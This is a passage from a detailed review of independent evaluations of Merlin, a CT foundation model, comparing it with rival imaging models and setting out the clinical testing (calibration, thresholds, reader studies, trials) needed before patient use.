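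The best protection is to test on scans from elsewhere. Bassi and colleagues have released 684 scans with reports from University Hospital Basel in Switzerland, and 445 of the scans show pancreatic tumours. These scans are useful for checking a pancreatic tumour detector, but a model that covers all 30 of Merlin's findings needs a much broader test set.

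## How well does Merlin do when other groups test it?

Most tests of Merlin measure how well it detects a given finding on a scan. A radiologist who sees a mass in the liver must also work out what kind of mass it is. In November 2026, University of Tokyo researchers tested Merlin on this task in *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026). They ran the released weights on scans from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, which supplied none of Merlin's training data, and had no model of their own in the comparison.

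### Telling liver tumours apart

Of the 517 patients, 103 had hepatocellular carcinoma, 100 had cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, and 96 had a haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. The other 218 had cancer that had spread to the liver, from the breast in 115 cases and the bowel in 103, which the team counted as one type, metastasis. Each examination covered four phases, one before the injection of dye and three after it, which helps tell tumours apart because they take up and lose the dye at different rates. Merlin accepts only one phase at a time, so the team processed each phase separately.

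For comparison, the team also tested RADAR, a model from Zhejiang University's First Affiliated Hospital in China. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 abdominal scans, roughly 26 times as many as Merlin was trained on. In their own study, it outperformed most of the 26 radiologists at detecting findings.

In the zero-shot test, Yamagishi and colleagues used Merlin's phenotype predictions instead of text phrases, and took the most probable of three phenotypes as its diagnosis. They left out patients with liver haemangiomas because Merlin has no corresponding phenotype. Merlin was right for 45.6% of the remaining 421 patients, which is worse than answering "metastasis" every time (52%). This is partly because the phenotype used for bile-duct cancer overlaps with the one for hepatocellular carcinoma. But Merlin also did badly on metastases, with an AUROC of 0.37, which means that patients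 with metastases tended to get a lower metastasis score than the others.

The team then trained a linear probe on each model's embeddings from all four phases, using about four fifths of the patients at a time and testing on the rest.

| Result | Merlin | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 45.6% (three tumour types) | 54.4% (four types) |
| Linear-probe accuracy, four types | 60.9% | 79.9% |
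| Bile-duct cancers recognised by the probe | 26 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Cancers the probe called haemangioma | 44 of 421 | 5 of 421 |

The last row matters most for patients, since mistaking a cancer for a harmless growth can delay treatment. RADAR made this mistake far more often in zero-shot use, with 129 of the 421 cancers. Both models' embeddings therefore contain information about tumour type that their standard outputs do not use, but Merlin's either contain less of it or hold it in a form that is harder to extract.

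Yamagishi and colleagues could not tell which of several differences explained RADAR's lead. RADAR had a larger training set, and it provides 256 numbers for the liver alone, while Merlin's 2,048 describe the whole abdomen. Across four phases, Merlin's probe used 8,192 numbers per patient but was trained on only about 414 patients, which makes overfitting more likely. The study covered one hospital and only tumours of at least 1 cm, and it did not test whether either model could find the tumours.

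### Lung-cancer screening

Merlin's weakest published result comes from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) trained classifiers on scans from 459 patients in the National Lung Screening Trial, a US study of people at high risk of lung cancer. They tested the classifiers on 153 other patients from the trial, 36 of whom had cancer. Merlin's AUROC was 0.507 on the original scans and 0.567 after a program removed everything above and below the lungs. With so few cancers, each figure is uncertain by about 0.11 either way, so neither is clearly better than guessing.

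After the trimming, Merlin's classifier was right for 118 of 153 patients (77.1%), one more than if it had labeled everyone healthy. Sybil, a model built for lung screening, had an AUROC of 0.886 on the original scans, though its developers had trained it on scans from the same trial.

This seems to contradict the developers' own chest test, in which Merlin's embeddings matched or beat those of three chest models. But the two tests differ in several ways:

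- **The disease.** Blankemeier and colleagues averaged results over 24 chest conditions, while Hoq and colleagues looked only for lung cancer, which may show as a single small nodule.
- **The scans.** Screening uses a low dose of X-rays, which makes the images grainier, and no contrast dye. Nearly all of Merlin's training scans were full-dose scans with dye.
- **The way of using the model.** Hoq and colleagues passed each slice through Merlin separately and then averaged the slices' scores, although Merlin was designed for whole volumes.
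- **The amount of training data.** The developers' probes learned from about 125 times as many scans as there were patients in the Arkansas training set, and those scans came from the test hospital.

In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) compared Merlin with their own model, VoxelFM, which they trained on more than 137,000 CT studies without any reports. They kept both models frozen and trained small classifiers on the features. For 18 common findings in the CT-RATE chest scans, Merlin had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.870 for VoxelFM and 0.574 for CT-CLIP, a model trained on those scans.

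Merlin did much worse on small targets. Its AUROC for blood clots in the lungs was 0.597, against 0.760 for VoxelFM. When the team trained each model to locate lung nodules, Merlin's average error was about 20 mm and VoxelFM's about 8 mm. In predicting which lung-cancer patients would survive three years, Merlin scored 0.511.

Other models show the same pattern. In *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested ten frozen CT encoders, including Merlin but none of their own, on chest scans from three sources. No encoder was consistently best, and performance varied much more between findings than between models. All ten easily detected medical devices and did moderately well on fluid. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.26 for solid lung nodules and 0.02 for partly solid ones. Chevli and colleagues attribute the low nodule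 scores to averaging a whole scan into one embedding, which dilutes the signal from a small lesion.

So the Arkansas result does not show that the developers' chest scores were wrong. It is also an unfair test of Merlin, because the scans were processed slice by slice and Merlin is designed for whole volumes. But screening has to find small nodules, and the other results suggest that Merlin would do poorly at this even with whole volumes.

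### Zero-shot scores at Stanford and Penn

Blankemeier and colleagues reported only F1 scores for their 30 abdominal findings, and they did not release the list of balanced cases used to compute them. Myronenko and colleagues point out that later results therefore can't be compared exactly with the published F1 of 0.741. Other groups have since measured Merlin's zero-shot AUROC for the same findings on Stanford's test scans, and their results differ widely.

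*Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, from researchers at Harvard and Dana-Farber, gives Merlin a score of 0.773. In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found 0.643 with the released labels and 0.603 with labels they had extracted again from the reports. Their own model scored 0.901 and 0.877, respectively. The scans are nearly the same, so most of the gap between 0.773 and 0.643 probably comes from the choice of phrases or from how each team treated findings that a report does not mention. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, longer phrases alone raised the French model Jolia's score from 0.762 to 0.817. They therefore probably underestimate what Merlin can do and overstate their model's lead over it.

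Even with better phrases, Merlin would not come close to the top of that comparison. RADAR's published weights scored 0.882 with the released labels, and a version trained only on the Merlin dataset scored 0.836. Unlike Merlin, both versions have the help of organ outlines when they process a new scan.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depend on the right part of the image. They erased the organ in which a finding lay, such as both kidneys for a kidney mass, and compared the effect with erasing an unrelated organ. On the Stanford scans, erasing the right organ lowered Merlin's AUROC by only 0.018 more than erasing the unrelated one, compared with 0.213 more for ORGANIC-3D. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Merlin's AUROC started at about 0.60 and had little room to fall. A test of left and right gives stronger evidence of a weakness.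 Merlin had to choose between two sentences, one placing a finding on the correct side of the body and the other on the wrong side. It chose correctly 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Eleven other sets of publicly released weights did little better on the abdominal scans, reaching at most 58%.

The Harvard group's own method shows how much Merlin loses by averaging. The group left Merlin frozen and used TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines organs, to divide the grid of cells from Merlin's image encoder into 44 body structures. They averaged the cells for each structure separately, then trained a small network to relate the structures to one another and to the matching parts of the report. This raised the AUROC on Stanford's test scans from 0.773 to 0.821, and giving more weight to the structures relevant to each finding raised it to 0.837.

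Training took less than an hour once the group had stored Merlin's features. Detection improved most for subtle problems in one organ, such as kidney cysts and calcium on the aortic valve, and less for free air and blood clots. On seven findings in chest scans from another collection, which the small network had not been trained on, the AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.740. Fine-tuning Merlin as well raised the AUROC by only 0.008 at Stanford, so the frozen encoder already provides most of the information this method can use.

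The largest zero-shot test of Merlin outside Stanford comes from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) compared Merlin with their own model, ACT, on abdominal scans from 14,290 Penn patients. ACT's abdominal training data came from the Merlin dataset, so both models were tested on scans from a different institution than the one that supplied their abdominal training data. Across 30 findings, Merlin's AUROC was 0.656 and ACT's was 0.683.

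ACT did best on 18 of the 30 findings, and its largest leads were in emergencies. For a blocked bowel, ACT scored 0.85, while none of the other five models, including Merlin, scored above 0.58. For free air, ACT scored 0.77 and Merlin no more than 0.65. Merlin stayed ahead on enlarged spleen, enlarged liver and fatty liver. As in the developers' own outside test, Merlin did poorly on emergencies that triage software would need to catch.

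*Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* introduces Percival, a newer model trained on more than 400,000 pairs of scans and reports from the Penn Medicine BioBank. It is unclear how Percival compares with Merlin. Wu and colleagues did not include Percival among the models they compared with ACT. A comparison on Penn's scans would favour Percival, so a useful one would need patients from a hospital other than Penn or Stanford.

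### Trained classifiers for abdominal disease

The gap between Merlin and newer models narrows when researchers train a classifier on top of each. Three groups have done this on Stanford's test scans, each comparing Merlin with its own model. Merlin had an advantage because the scanners, patients and reporting style were similar to those in its training data.

In the VoxelFM study, Merlin had an AUROC of 0.810 for the 30 findings and VoxelFM had 0.797, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (Drexel, Kainz and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.867 for Merlin, 0.838 for VoxelFM and 0.871 for the group's own model, TAP-JEPA, which learned to predict hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. TAP-JEPA's lead over Merlin is also within the margin of error, although its training used 1,622 hours on Nvidia H200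 processors, compared with about 160 hours on a single, slower processor for Merlin. TAP-JEPA's training data also included Stanford scans.

Merlin scored 0.057 higher in the second study than in the first. Both used the same weights and official test split, so the difference presumably comes from the classifiers and the handling of labels. It is larger than the gap between Merlin and either rival, so rankings based on scores from different studies are unreliable.

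Pillar-0, from Berkeley and UCSF, has a stronger claim to have overtaken Merlin. Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pillar-0*, trained it on 42,990 abdominal scans from a large academic centre, along with scans of the chest, head and breast. On 14,230 further abdominal scans from the same centre, its average AUROC was 0.864. Across all the body regions they tested, it beat Merlin and three general medical models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba by 0.078 to 0.158. Those were Pillar-0's home patients, so its results at Stanford are more informative. According to Yala Lab's *Pillar-0 Overview*, the average AUROCs there were:

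| Model | Source of abdominal training scans | AUROC on Stanford scans |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Stanford | 0.806 |
| Pillar-0 | Stanford only | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0 | UCSF only | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0 | Both | 0.849 |

Pillar-0 therefore beat Merlin on Stanford scans without having trained on any, though only by 0.016. The developers were again testing their own model, but Adam Yala of Berkeley, whose laboratory released Pillar-0, is also a co-author of the Merlin paper, and Longchao Liu is named on both papers. The team knew how to run Merlin properly, so they are less likely to have misconfigured it.

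A more neutral test of the two models comes from Egypt, in *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026). Elbakry, Sheha and colleagues had no competing model of their own. They fine-tuned several existing models on 760 patients from one hospital, then tested them on 219 other patients from the same hospital and 169 from a second one. The models had to detect 53 abdominal diseases from scans taken without contrast dye, and were graded against reports on scans taken with dye.

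At the second hospital, Merlin's average AUROC was 0.631 and Pillar-0's was 0.627. When the models could also use the scans with dye, the scores were 0.686 and 0.667. With so few patients, the two models are best considered tied. Pillar-0 did better on the kidneys and pancreas, and Merlin did better on the liver. Moving to the second hospital also lowered Merlin's score with dye, which was 0.765 at the first.

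### Reports, similar scans and organ outlines

Elbakry and colleagues also tested report writing, which the developers had already found to be Merlin's weakest task. They scored drafts from 0 to 100 using GREEN, which measures how well a draft's clinical content agrees with the radiologist's report. Before fine-tuning, Merlin scored 6.3 at the first hospital. Fine-tuning raised this to 35.0, but CT2Rep, a model originally built for chest scans, reached 65.0 after the same training. At the second hospital, Merlin scored 26.6 and CT2Rep 40.5.

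In the VoxelFM study, a report generator built on frozen Merlin scored 0.327 for the findings it mentioned on chest scans, compared with 0.432 for one built on frozen VoxelFM. With VoxelFM, an ordinary classifier outperformed the report generator on all 18 findings. A hospital that wants a list of likely findings would therefore do better to train a classifier than to extract the list from generated reports.

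*nnFoundation*, whose developers trained two models of their own on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes, gives a much closer result. On Stanford's reports, Merlin had a BLEU score of 0.170 and the better of the two models had 0.172. But BLEU counts matching strings of words, and Elbakry and colleagues warn that standard phrases raise such scores, while a missed or invented disease barely lowers them. This is a particular problem with reports based on a template, such as Stanford's.

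Merlin also did about as well as the nnFoundation models at finding similar scans across five collections. In the VoxelFM study, however, every model was close to chance on a related task, picking out a chest scan with the same abnormality. Merlin ranked the right scan in the top ten of 100 in 13.2% of searches, compared with 10% by guessing.

To test how well the models outline organs, the VoxelFM team froze each model's encoder and trained a small decoder on it. Merlin reached a Dice score of 0.751 over 117 structures, compared with 0.889 for VoxelFM and 0.883 for the older M3D. This test was more demanding for Merlin than the one its developers ran, in which they trained the encoder too. The nnFoundation team compared earlier foundation models across 34 collections, and none beat nnU-Net, even with fine-tuning. nnU-Net, a specialist program, had also narrowly beaten Merlin in the Merlin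 developers' test.

### Where Merlin stands in late 2026

The table gives the main results with the best score in each study. Scores are AUROCs unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Test data | Merlin | Best score | Who had an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four liver tumour types, linear probe | 517 patients, Beijing | 60.9% right | 79.9% (RADAR) | Neither |
| Lung cancer | 153 screening patients, US | 0.567 | 0.886 (Sybil) | Sybil: trained on the same trial |
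| 18 chest findings, trained classifier | CT-RATE | 0.798 | 0.870 (VoxelFM) | VoxelFM: testers' model |
| 30 abdominal findings, zero-shot | Stanford test split | 0.643 | 0.901 (ORGANIC-3D) | Merlin: home data. ORGANIC-3D: testers' model, also trained at Stanford |
| The same, with organ-by-organ adaptation | Stanford test split | 0.773 | 0.837 (adapted Merlin) | Adapted Merlin: testers' method |
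| 30 abdominal findings, zero-shot | 14,290 patients, Penn | 0.656 | 0.683 (ACT) | ACT: testers' model |
| 30 abdominal findings, trained classifier | Stanford test split | 0.810 | 0.810 (Merlin) | Merlin: home data. VoxelFM: testers' model |
| 30 abdominal findings, trained classifier | Stanford test split | 0.867 | 0.871 (TAP-JEPA) | Merlin: home data. TAP-JEPA: testers' model, also trained on Stanford scans |
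| Abdominal findings | Stanford scans | 0.806 | 0.849 (Pillar-0) | Merlin: home data. Pillar-0: testers' model, also trained at Stanford |
| 53 abdominal diseases, no dye | 169 patients, second Egyptian hospital | 0.631 | 0.631 (Merlin) | Neither |
| Report writing | The same 169 patients | GREEN 26.6 | 40.5 (CT2Rep) | Neither |
| Report writing | Stanford reports | BLEU 0.170 | 0.172 (nnFoundation) | Merlin: home data. nnFoundation: testers' model |

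Merlin is still competitive at detecting common abdominal conditions when a hospital has labelled scans to train a classifier on. The Egyptian study is the best evidence for this, because neither Merlin nor its rivals had an advantage there. The Stanford results also support this, but Merlin would have done worse if the tests had used another hospital's patients. Merlin's results on organ size have also held up at Penn.

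Newer models have outperformed Merlin in zero-shot detection, distinguishing between liver tumours and writing reports. Merlin beat chest models in its developers' test, but it has since lost that lead to VoxelFM and others. Most of the studies that rank Merlin lower come from teams with a rival model to promote, so the exact margins are doubtful. But the Tokyo and Egyptian teams had no rival model to promote, and they also found Merlin far behind in tumour diagnosis and report writing.

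A hospital that already runs Merlin could try the simpler step of averaging its features organ by organ, as the Harvard group did, before switching to another model. A hospital that doesn't yet use a model should compare Merlin with at least Pillar-0 and RADAR on its own scans, using the same labels and the same kind of classifier for each.

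## What must be tested before Merlin can be relied on for patients?

A comparison with Pillar-0 and RADAR would show which model detects the most on a hospital's own scans, but not whether patients fare better when radiologists use that model. Nobody appears to have registered a trial of Merlin, published a reader study (in which radiologists read the same cases with and without the software), or tested it prospectively, on patients as they arrive.

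Evidence for a diagnostic tool usually builds up in steps, from cheap tests on old scans to expensive ones on patients:

| Step | What it would establish | Done for Merlin? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version and the task | What exactly the later results apply to | Weights are fixed, but there is no clinical task |
| Test on stored scans, with expert labels and natural disease rates | Missed cases and false alarms in ordinary practice | In part |
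| Reader study | Whether radiologists do better with the software | No |
| Silent running on live scans | Whether the software works on everything the scanners produce | No |
| Prospective trial | Whether care or health improves | No |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether performance lasts | Not yet relevant |

Researchers have agreed on reporting guidelines for much of this work. STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy studies, TRIPOD+AI (2024) prediction models, DECIDE-AI (2022) the first small studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) randomised trials. These guidelines list what a study should report, such as the software version and how the team chose its patients. They don't set a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow them fully and still find that the tool isn't useful.

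### The version and the task

Merlin's main weights have not changed since 2024, but the conflicting zero-shot scores on Stanford's scans suggest that results also depend on how a team uses the model. A fixed version therefore also has to include the phrases, the scan preparation, the rule for choosing one series from an examination, and the threshold for raising an alarm. If a hospital changes any of these, the earlier results may no longer apply.

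The task must be defined just as precisely. "Moving adults' emergency scans with free air to the top of the reading queue" is specific enough to test, unlike "reading abdominal CT", because it establishes which patients count and the consequences of an error. Yamagishi and colleagues also argue for testing AI on its intended task. When their Merlin-based classifier had to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from haemangioma, a harmless growth, it labelled 18 of 103 cancers as haemangiomas. A test of whether the model detects liver masses would not reveal that error.

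### Labels that do not depend on the original report

Most of Merlin's scores measure agreement with radiologists' reports, and radiologists miss things. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026), doctors using an AI tool for liver tumours found 51 previously missed lesions, 15 of them malignant, and amended 37 reports. Scoring that tool against the original reports would have counted many of these lesions as false alarms.

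Findings that a report doesn't mention also complicate testing. As Myronenko and colleagues explain, Merlin's developers excluded these cases from the zero-shot test, while the VoxelFM study counted them as negative. Excluding them removes many of the patients the software would be used on in practice. Counting them as negative is more realistic, but it mislabels some patients who do have the finding.

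The usual remedy is to have several radiologists read each test scan independently, and to confirm cancers from tissue samples or later scans. That is slow, so *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a faster method to label pancreatic tumours. Two AI models checked each scan in the collections that lacked expert outlines. Radiologists then reviewed the scans on which the models disagreed, and about 5% of those that had passed automatically. If both models missed a tumour, a radiologist would review the scan only if it was in that 5%. If this method is used to test Merlin, neither model should have been trained on Stanford's reports, because it might then miss the same things Merlin does.

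The Beijing liver study comes closest to what is needed, because its labels came from tissue samples or clinical diagnoses. But every patient in it had a tumour, so it can't show how often Merlin would raise a false alarm in people without a tumour.

### Natural disease rates

Most findings are far less common in a hospital than in the developers' balanced test, and this changes what a positive result means. For a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%, the results for 1,000 patients would be:

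| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 375 | 15 |
| Other patients flagged | 125 | 245 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 375 ÷ 500 = 75% | 15 ÷ 260 = 6% |

The general formula, with p as the share of patients who are ill, is:

chance that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

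A negative result is correct more often at the lower rate, for 735 of the 740 unflagged patients, because 98% of all the patients were healthy to begin with. The result lowers a patient's chance of illness only from 2% to 0.7%.

*Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* reports that Merlin, tested with newly written phrases on the full, unbalanced Stanford test set, had an AUROC of 0.72 and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.64. If sensitivity and specificity were both 64%, a positive result for a finding present in 2% of patients would be right only 3.5% of the time. Better phrases might raise that figure.

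### Choosing a threshold

A model's threshold is the score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The next table again uses 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill. It assumes that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the middle threshold gives the 75% figures above. Such a model has an AUROC of 0.83, close to Merlin's average of 0.81 for phenotypes.

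| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 604 | 3% |
| Middle | 15 | 5 | 245 | 6% |
| High | 8 | 12 | 49 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 28 false alarms for each extra case caught. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 90. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. If a false alarm means that a radiologist opens a scan a few minutes early, 90 may be acceptable for finding one more perforated bowel. If it leads to a biopsy, even 28 may be too many. The hospital should choose the threshold on one group of patients and measure the results on another, because results from the same group will overstate the model's performance.

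False alarms also add up when a model looks for many things at once. Suppose Merlin checked healthy patients for 30 findings, with 95% specificity for each. If the errors were independent, 79% of these patients would get at least one false alarm, and 26% would even if the specificity were 99%.

Some findings that Merlin flags will be correct but unhelpful. CT scans often show incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan. A small cyst can lead to another scan, more radiation and months of worry. In the liver study, 36 of the 51 newly found lesions were not malignant. A trial should therefore count the follow-up tests Merlin causes as well as the diseases it finds.

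### Patients, contrast phases and scanners

An average score can hide poor results in some groups. Blankemeier and colleagues give no results by sex, age, ethnicity or body size, and nobody else seems to have published such an analysis of Merlin itself.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 tumour-detection models, not including Merlin, on six collections of scans, one of which was the Merlin dataset. They describe racial disparities as "severe and systemic". On the Merlin scans, eight of the models detected no pancreatic tumours in Black patients, and the other four detected exactly half. But the reported scores are consistent with a test that included 48 tumour scans from white patients and only two from Black patients and one from a Pacific Islander. That is far too few to show a disparity or rule one out.

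Their comparison by age includes more cases. In a collection from the US East Coast, the widely used nnU-Net detected 52% of pancreatic tumours in patients aged 20 to 40 and 76% in those aged 60 to 80. But its specificity was higher in the younger group, at 90% compared with 77%. The model was less likely to flag a tumour in younger patients, whether or not they had one, so a lower threshold for them might fix part of the problem. The F1 scores, 0.55 for the younger group and 0.84 for the older, exaggerate the gap because tumours were much more common among the older patients.

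Gaps of this kind may depend on which patients are in the training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a chest X-ray model did worse in younger and older patients, who were underrepresented in its training data, than in those aged 40 to 64. The model also did better on men than on women in all three collections tested. Most of Merlin's patients were women, so Merlin may not have the same gap between men and women.

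Measuring Merlin's sensitivity within a patient group would take many scans. With 100 positive cases in a group, a measured sensitivity of 75% is uncertain by about 8.5 percentage points either way. If a finding is present in 2% of patients, getting 100 positive cases would take about 5,000 scans from that group. The Stanford test set has 5,137 scans in total. If about 5% come from Black patients, as in the full collection, it would contain about five positive cases of such a finding among Black patients.

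The **contrast phase** could matter more than any of these. Merlin's training data included very few scans without contrast dye, though hospitals often use such scans for suspected kidney stones. In a Northern California collection, the best model in Chen and colleagues' comparison detected 71% of pancreatic tumours on venous scans and 14% on scans without dye. Elbakry and colleagues saw a similar pattern after fine-tuning Merlin. At their second hospital, its AUROC for the pancreas was 0.62 without dye and 0.86 with several phases, though the number of cases was small. The gap was narrower for the liver, at 0.71 and 0.78. On chest scans without dye at Penn, Wu and colleagues found that zero-shot Merlin was close to chance for lung nodules (0.54) and medical devices (0.50). Those scans also covered a different body region from Merlin's training data, so the missing dye explains only part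 of the result.

The effect of **scanner make** is hard to judge from the developers' outside tests because several things changed together. At the out-of-state site, nearly all the scans came from GE machines, a make included in Merlin's training data, but the slices were thick and the patients were older. At the site with Canon scanners, the slices were thin. A hospital that uses several makes of scanner on similar patients could separate these effects. It could also compare results by body width, since Merlin's image preparation crops the sides of large patients.

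*State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) offers a way to record such gaps. It rates datasets as low, medium or high risk on several kinds of bias, including race, region, scanning protocol and labelling, and calls the overall bias critical if five or more are high. The Merlin dataset is clearly at risk of region and protocol bias, because all its scans come from one hospital and nearly all were taken in one contrast phase.

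### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have it. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability were ten times too high, the AUROC would be unchanged, but doctors who believed the probabilities would order far too many tests.

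*MedJev* (2026) evaluates another medical AI model, which predicted an average risk of death of 31% for hospital patients, when 2.6% of them died. Recalibrating the model corrected its probabilities without changing its AUROC, but corrections fitted on one dataset did not consistently work on another.

There is little evidence on how well Merlin is calibrated. Hoq and colleagues found their Merlin-based classifiers for lung cancer poorly calibrated, but those classifiers barely distinguished between patients in any case. Merlin's phenotype probabilities reflect how often Stanford's patients, most of them inpatients or emergency cases, received each diagnosis code. The probabilities are likely to be too high for a clinic with healthier patients, which would have to recalibrate them on its own records before showing them to a doctor.

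### Radiologists and live scans

A model's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it would help a radiologist. Merlin might find only what radiologists already see, or radiologists might stop looking when it reports nothing. A reader study can detect both problems if each radiologist reads the same scans with and without Merlin, some weeks apart, and the set includes cases that Merlin gets wrong.

Rival models have at least been compared with radiologists, as the Zhejiang model was in *RADAR*. In *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026), two junior and two senior radiologists read scans from five Chinese centres without seeing the model's answers, and the developers compared their model with the more accurate senior reader in each group of patients. They did not test how well radiologists and the model perform together, or calculate beforehand how many cases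 they needed.

The next step is silent running, in which the software processes every new scan but nobody treating the patient sees the output. This exposes problems that may be absent from a curated research collection, such as the wrong series arriving from the scanner or a patient who moved. Veeva's *rapid abdominal diagnosis with ai radiology*, a registry entry for RADAR, describes an observational study with an estimated enrolment of two million patients that excludes poor-quality scans, including those blurred by breathing or taken with the patient's arms at their sides. A silent test of Merlin should include such scans, because patients who can't hold their breath or raise their arms are often the sickest. At 100 abdominal scans a day, a hospital would need about 50 days to collect 100 cases of a finding present in 2% of patients.

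AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) describes a one-week test, on live scans, of a system built on the brain-scan model NeuroVFM. The system sorted more than 1,100 scans into urgent and non-urgent with 92.6% accuracy, but its reports missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one (14%). A triage tool for abdominal scans could also have high overall accuracy and still miss dangerous findings.

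The liver study is a good model for a prospective trial. It had one well-defined task, and its developers followed a study at several centres with a registered trial in which doctors used the tool. They recorded the effects on care, which included the 37 amended reports, 22 referrals to specialist teams and changes to some patients' treatment. But the trial had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show how many of the 15 cancers a second radiologist would have found, or whether finding them earlier helped the patients. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* calls for comparative studies in different health systems. A trial of Merlin could go further by showing doctors its output for a random half of the scans and comparing missed diagnoses, extra tests and patients' health between the halves.

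After launch, a hospital would have to keep checking Merlin's accuracy, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can change it. Radiologists see the false alarms, so those are easy to track, but finding missed cases requires re-reading a random sample of the scans that Merlin did not flag. If the developers change the weights, the hospital should repeat at least the tests on stored scans and in silent mode before switching to the new version.

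### Predicting disease from scans taken for other reasons

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score might not improve anyone's health. A surgeon knows what to do when software correctly detects free air, but a correct estimate that someone has a 15% chance of developing osteoporosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, the patient accepts treatment, and the treatment works in people identified this way.

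Predicting disease from a scan the patient has already had is worth trying because it needs no extra radiation or appointment. *Merlin Plus* similarly argues that software could pick out suspicious tumours on routine scans of people without symptoms, and doctors could then confirm them with targeted examinations. Merlin's developers chose their six diseases partly because early treatment can help, and the five-year window partly to leave time for it. Osteoporosis is the most promising of the six because Merlin predicted it best and drugs that reduce fractures already exist.

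The main worry is overdiagnosis, which means finding a condition that would never have harmed the patient. People with a slightly raised risk might take drugs for years to prevent an illness they were never going to get. The danger is greater for hospital patients, because some will die of whatever brought them to hospital before a slow disease could affect them. A vague warning is worse still, because it gives a doctor nothing specific to treat. The Glyph study, for example, linked one image feature to 96 diagnoses.

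Merlin's training labels may also make disease risks look higher than they are. Blankemeier and colleagues counted a patient as positive if a diagnosis appeared within five years, but as healthy only if the records covered all five years. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will be diagnosed within that time, and half of all patients move to another hospital midway. The records might then contain 75 positive patients and 450 healthy ones, so the apparent risk would be 14% instead of 10%. In the actual training data, 11% to 22% of the usable patients were positive, depending on the disease.

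Diagnosis codes are also a poor measure of success because doctors who order more tests after seeing a high score will record more diagnoses, which will make the score seem right. A trial should therefore count fractures, heart attacks and deaths. Researchers could calculate Merlin's score for every patient and show it only to the doctors of a randomly chosen half. Before that, a much cheaper study of stored records could check whether the score improves on a doctor's ordinary estimate.

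Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the patients Merlin flags have a 10% chance of a fracture within five years, and treatment cuts it to 7%. If every patient in the informed group took the treatment, the trial would need about 1,350 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If only half took it, that group's average risk would fall only to 8.5%, and the trial would need about 5,850 in each group.

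## Is there evidence that such tools make assessment faster?

Nobody seems to have timed radiologists with and without Merlin, and the *Nature* paper by Blankemeier and colleagues reports no reading times. The nearest evidence is a small timed study of *Astra*, the report-writing tool that uses Merlin's image encoder. Radiologists using it drafted abdominal reports 6% to 16% faster. Similar tools, such as triage software and drafted reports, often save time at one step, but in the largest randomised trial patients were not diagnosed any sooner.

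### Where the waiting happens

A patient's wait has three stages, and each proposed use of Merlin would act mainly on one of them.

| Stage | How long it can take | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the scan to the start of reading | Minutes to days | Triage |
| Reading the scan and writing the report | About 15 to 20 minutes | Drafted reports, automatic measurements, retrieval of similar cases |
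| From the report to a treatment decision | Minutes for a stroke, weeks for a suspected cancer | Alerts to the treating doctors, or a suggested diagnosis that makes further tests unnecessary |

Reading the scan is usually the shortest stage. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey of neuroradiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them, 12 of 21 neuroradiologists said they reported a CT scan in under 10 minutes, while 45 of 55 referring doctors said they waited between one and 24 hours for the report. At Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, CT reports took 4.5 days on average and sometimes more than 20, according to *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*. A 20-minute read is 0.3% of 4.5 days, so halving it would not noticeably shorten that patient's wait. Faster reading helps mainly by shortening the queue for other patients.

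Automatic measurements would save only the time a radiologist spends measuring, for example to track a tumour's size. Retrieving similar cases could help with an unfamiliar finding, but the radiologist would then need time to look through them.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

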